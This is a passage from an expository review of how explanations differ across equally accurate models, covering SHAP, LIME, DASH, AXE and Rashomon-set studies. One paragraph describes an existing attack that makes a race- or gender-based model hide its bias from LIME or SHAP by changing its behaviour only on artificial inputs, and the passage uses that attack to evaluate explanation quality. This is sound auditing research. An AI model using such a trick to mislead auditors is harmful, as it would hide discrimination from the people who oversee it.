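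Ensembles can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. With 20 members, the German Credit ensembles abstained for 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. Each prediction also needs 10 or 20 networks instead of one. This adds little computation for the networks with a few small layers that Black and colleagues used on tabular data, but a lot for a large image model.

### Later ways of combining explanations

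Caraker and colleagues average the absolute SHAP values of independently trained models, a method they call DASH. It avoids the impossibility they proved for correlated features by letting interchangeable features tie instead of ranking every pair. An exact tie requires each feature in a correlated group to dominate in the same number of models. Selecting models for diversity brought the features in a group only slightly closer together than changing the seed did.

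Taking absolute values discards the sign of each attribution. If one model gives two features the attributions (3, −1) and another gives (−1, 3), DASH reports (2, 2), which hides that the models disagree about whether each feature counts for or against the prediction.

Bensmail describes two methods that report the variation as well as the average. Rashomon importance distributions (2023) estimate how a feature's importance varies over a set of good models and over altered versions of the data. Cavus and colleagues (2025) average curves that show how the prediction changes with one feature, and add bands to mark where the models differ.

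*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) applies majority voting to natural-language explanations. A language model agent groups claims with the same meaning across a set of near-optimal explanations and records the share of explanations that contain each claim. The summary keeps the majority view, on the grounds that a claim recurring across independently seeded explanations is far more likely to reflect a real relationship in the data.

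That argument depends on the errors being independent. If each of 11 explanations has an independent 30% chance of making a certain false claim, the majority makes it only 8% of the time. If all 11 tend to make the same error together, the chance stays close to 30%. Explanations of the same dataset share at least the quirks of that dataset, so the real benefit is probably between these two cases.

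### Does agreement track the truth?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for real data, so in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 datasets from known formulas. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions. For each dataset they collected ten of the best models, with accuracies within three percentage points of one another. The models came from several families, including neural networks.

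They measured explanation agreement by ranking the features by average absolute attribution in each model and correlating the rankings. Prediction agreement was the share of inputs to which two models gave the same label. They then compared both with two measures of truth:

- Direction alignment changes one feature and checks whether the explanation implies the same direction of change as the real outcome.
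- Strength alignment correlates the model's ranking of the features with the ranking from the true formula.

The table shows how strongly agreement correlated with each.

| Explanation method | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
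| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When good models agree on which features matter most, their ranking is usually close to the true one. With SHAP, agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in strength alignment but only 11% of the variation in direction alignment, so it is a poor indicator of whether the explanations correctly show that a feature raises or lowers the outcome. For direction with SHAP, explanation agreement and prediction agreement are practically equally informative, although Wang and colleagues write that explanation agreement is consistently more informative.

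This may be partly because the agreement measure uses absolute attributions, so two models can agree perfectly while giving a feature opposite signs. A measure that took signs into account might predict direction better.

The strong result for strength is limited by how Wang and colleagues obtained the "true" ranking, which was by applying SHAP or LIME to the true formula. Any bias in SHAP therefore affects both rankings, and comparing them can't reveal it. Their result shows that agreement is a good sign that the models have learned the right formula, but it doesn't show that SHAP ranks the formula's features correctly.

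If two models' errors are independent, their rankings should agree more the closer each is to the true ranking. Two rankings that each correlate with the true one at 0.9 would correlate with each other at about 0.81, while two that each correlate with it at 0.6 would correlate with each other at about 0.36. Low agreement means that at least one model's ranking must be far from the true one, but high agreement means that both are close to it only if the models don't share an error.

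Averaging the ten models' explanations modestly improved SHAP's direction alignment but did not remove the worst cases, in which SHAP's strength alignment for a single model fell to about 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that low agreement between explanations is a clear warning, but that high agreement does not guarantee they are right.

### Agreement and disagreement that come from the method

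In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) show how an explanation method can make models appear to agree. They trained 85 models on house prices and another 85 on wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. Under SHAP, the top feature differed between models in 10% of pairwise comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. Under LIME, it differed in only 3% and less than 1%. LIME may fail to reveal differences between the models, so anyone who used it alone could wrongly conclude that they work alike.

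They also tested whether SHAP's disagreements were real. If model A's top feature is location and model B's is income, changing the location should affect A more than B, and changing the income should affect B more than A. At least one of these predictions failed in 76% of the disagreements about houses and 66% of those about wine. If each prediction were a coin toss, at least one would fail 75% of the time, so the disagreements did about as well as chance for houses and somewhat better for wine.

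Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method. This is plausible, but the test shifts one feature by a fixed amount, while SHAP compares the prediction with an average over many inputs. So a model could fail the test even if SHAP computed its values correctly. The evidence also doesn't cover neural networks, because only tree-based models were accurate enough to qualify.

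### The case for different explanations

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that when two equally accurate models work differently, their explanations should differ, because the difference helps a developer choose between them. They call this principle model relativism. They therefore see disagreement as useful in such cases, whereas this section has so far treated it as a fault to reduce. Their second principle, on-manifold evaluation, is that models which work the same way on realistic inputs should get the same explanation, even if they behave differently on inputs that never occur.

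The argument against averaging is strongest when one model does something objectionable. Suppose ten networks decide on loans, and gender has an attribution of 0.5 in one and zero in the other nine. The average is 0.05, which a reader would probably ignore. If the bank uses the one that relies on gender, the average hides that reliance from an auditor who needs to know about it.

Rawal and colleagues measure the quality of an explanation with a method called AXE, which does not require a known correct attribution. For each input, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ real records most similar to the input on those features. It then predicts the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those records. The score is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual output. An explanation scores well if its top features are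 enough to predict the model's output.

The main test uses an existing attack designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. The attack takes a model that decides by race or gender and changes its behaviour only on the artificial inputs that these methods create. The model still discriminates against real people, but the explanation attributes its decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues set up ten such models on three datasets about credit and crime, and scored an honest explanation against the misleading ones.

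AXE scored the honest explanation higher in all ten cases, giving it at least 0.95 and the misleading ones at most 0.77. Two existing measures alter the features and test how the model's output changes. One of them ranked a misleading explanation higher than the honest one, or failed to distinguish the two, in three of the ten cases, and the other did so in seven. Both measures run the model on the same kind of unrealistic input that the attack exploits.

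The test suits AXE well because these models decide by a single feature on real data, so that feature alone is nearly enough to predict every decision. AXE would be less effective at separating features that overlap. AXE uses only the model's predictions on real records, so two models that make the same predictions on those records get the same scores for any explanation.

In the hospital with two identical temperature columns, AXE would rate $x_1$ and $x_2$ as equally good explanations of the model $2x_1$, even though the model never uses $x_2$. This is not a flaw under the on-manifold principle, because the two columns can't be told apart on real patients. But it limits AXE's use for model relativism, because AXE can reveal a difference in mechanism between models only if their predictions on the data differ.

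### Identical taxis that fail differently

These hidden differences can matter when conditions change. The hospital's three models agree on every existing record, but they could give a patient different probabilities if one thermometer broke. Gross, Betten and Spieker found something similar in trained networks in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025).

Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. Each network started from a different random seed and learned to imitate an optimal strategy that the researchers had computed for completing five jobs. Because passengers appear at random places, a few test drives could not establish that two networks behave identically. The researchers instead used a model checker, a program that works out every situation a network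 can reach and how likely each one is. It showed that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed all five jobs.

The gradients of these 82 networks gave different rankings of the input features. For example, some ranked fuel second, and others the taxi's horizontal position. Gross and colleagues took five networks with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

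| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With seven jobs, one network always succeeded and two always failed, although no test with five jobs could have told them apart. This is good evidence that networks can behave identically in one setting and still differ in important ways.

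It is weaker evidence that the attributions revealed those differences. All five networks had different rankings, so there was no comparison group with identical rankings. Several of the 82 did have identical rankings, and Gross and colleagues could have checked whether those also diverged when the number of jobs rose. If they did, the attributions would not have been a useful warning. They also didn't test whether networks whose attributions differ more diverge sooner.

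With seven jobs, the majority vote did as well as the best network, but with eight it always failed, while network 2 sometimes succeeded. Gross and colleagues also built a "permissive" policy that allows any action at least one of the five networks would choose. The model checker could always find a successful route among those actions, even with ten jobs. This is a best case, because it assumes the right action is picked at every step. But it shows that when the networks disagreed, the vote discarded some useful actions.

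### Learning about the data or auditing a model

Whether to average explanations depends on what someone wants to learn from them. A scientist who asks which genes are associated with a disease is using the networks to learn about the data, so differences between equally good networks are uncertainty about the answer. It makes sense to average the explanations, report their spread, and distrust a feature that matters in only some of the networks. The results of Wang and colleagues support this approach for ranking features, but much less for finding the direction of their effects.

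Scientists often skip this step and read one model's explanation as a fact about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% did so, though only 16.1% did in leading journals. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing these with experiments or causal inference. Researchers can use agreement across models to help decide which hypotheses to test first.

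When an auditor asks why a bank's network refused a particular applicant, the features other networks would have relied on are no evidence about that decision. An explanation can be correct even if it fits no other network. The auditor needs to check it against the network's own behaviour, for example by changing the features it names, and to allow for the limits of the explanation method. Comparing the network with equally accurate ones can still show that the bank had an alternative that did not rely on gender, or suggest which unusual conditions to test before they arise.

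The two aims are closer if the bank makes its decisions with the whole ensemble. If it averages the members' outputs, the mean attribution from gradients or Integrated Gradients also explains the system in use, as it does for posterior samples. However, the bank has to run every member for every applicant. And if all the members rely on a proxy for gender, the ensemble does too.
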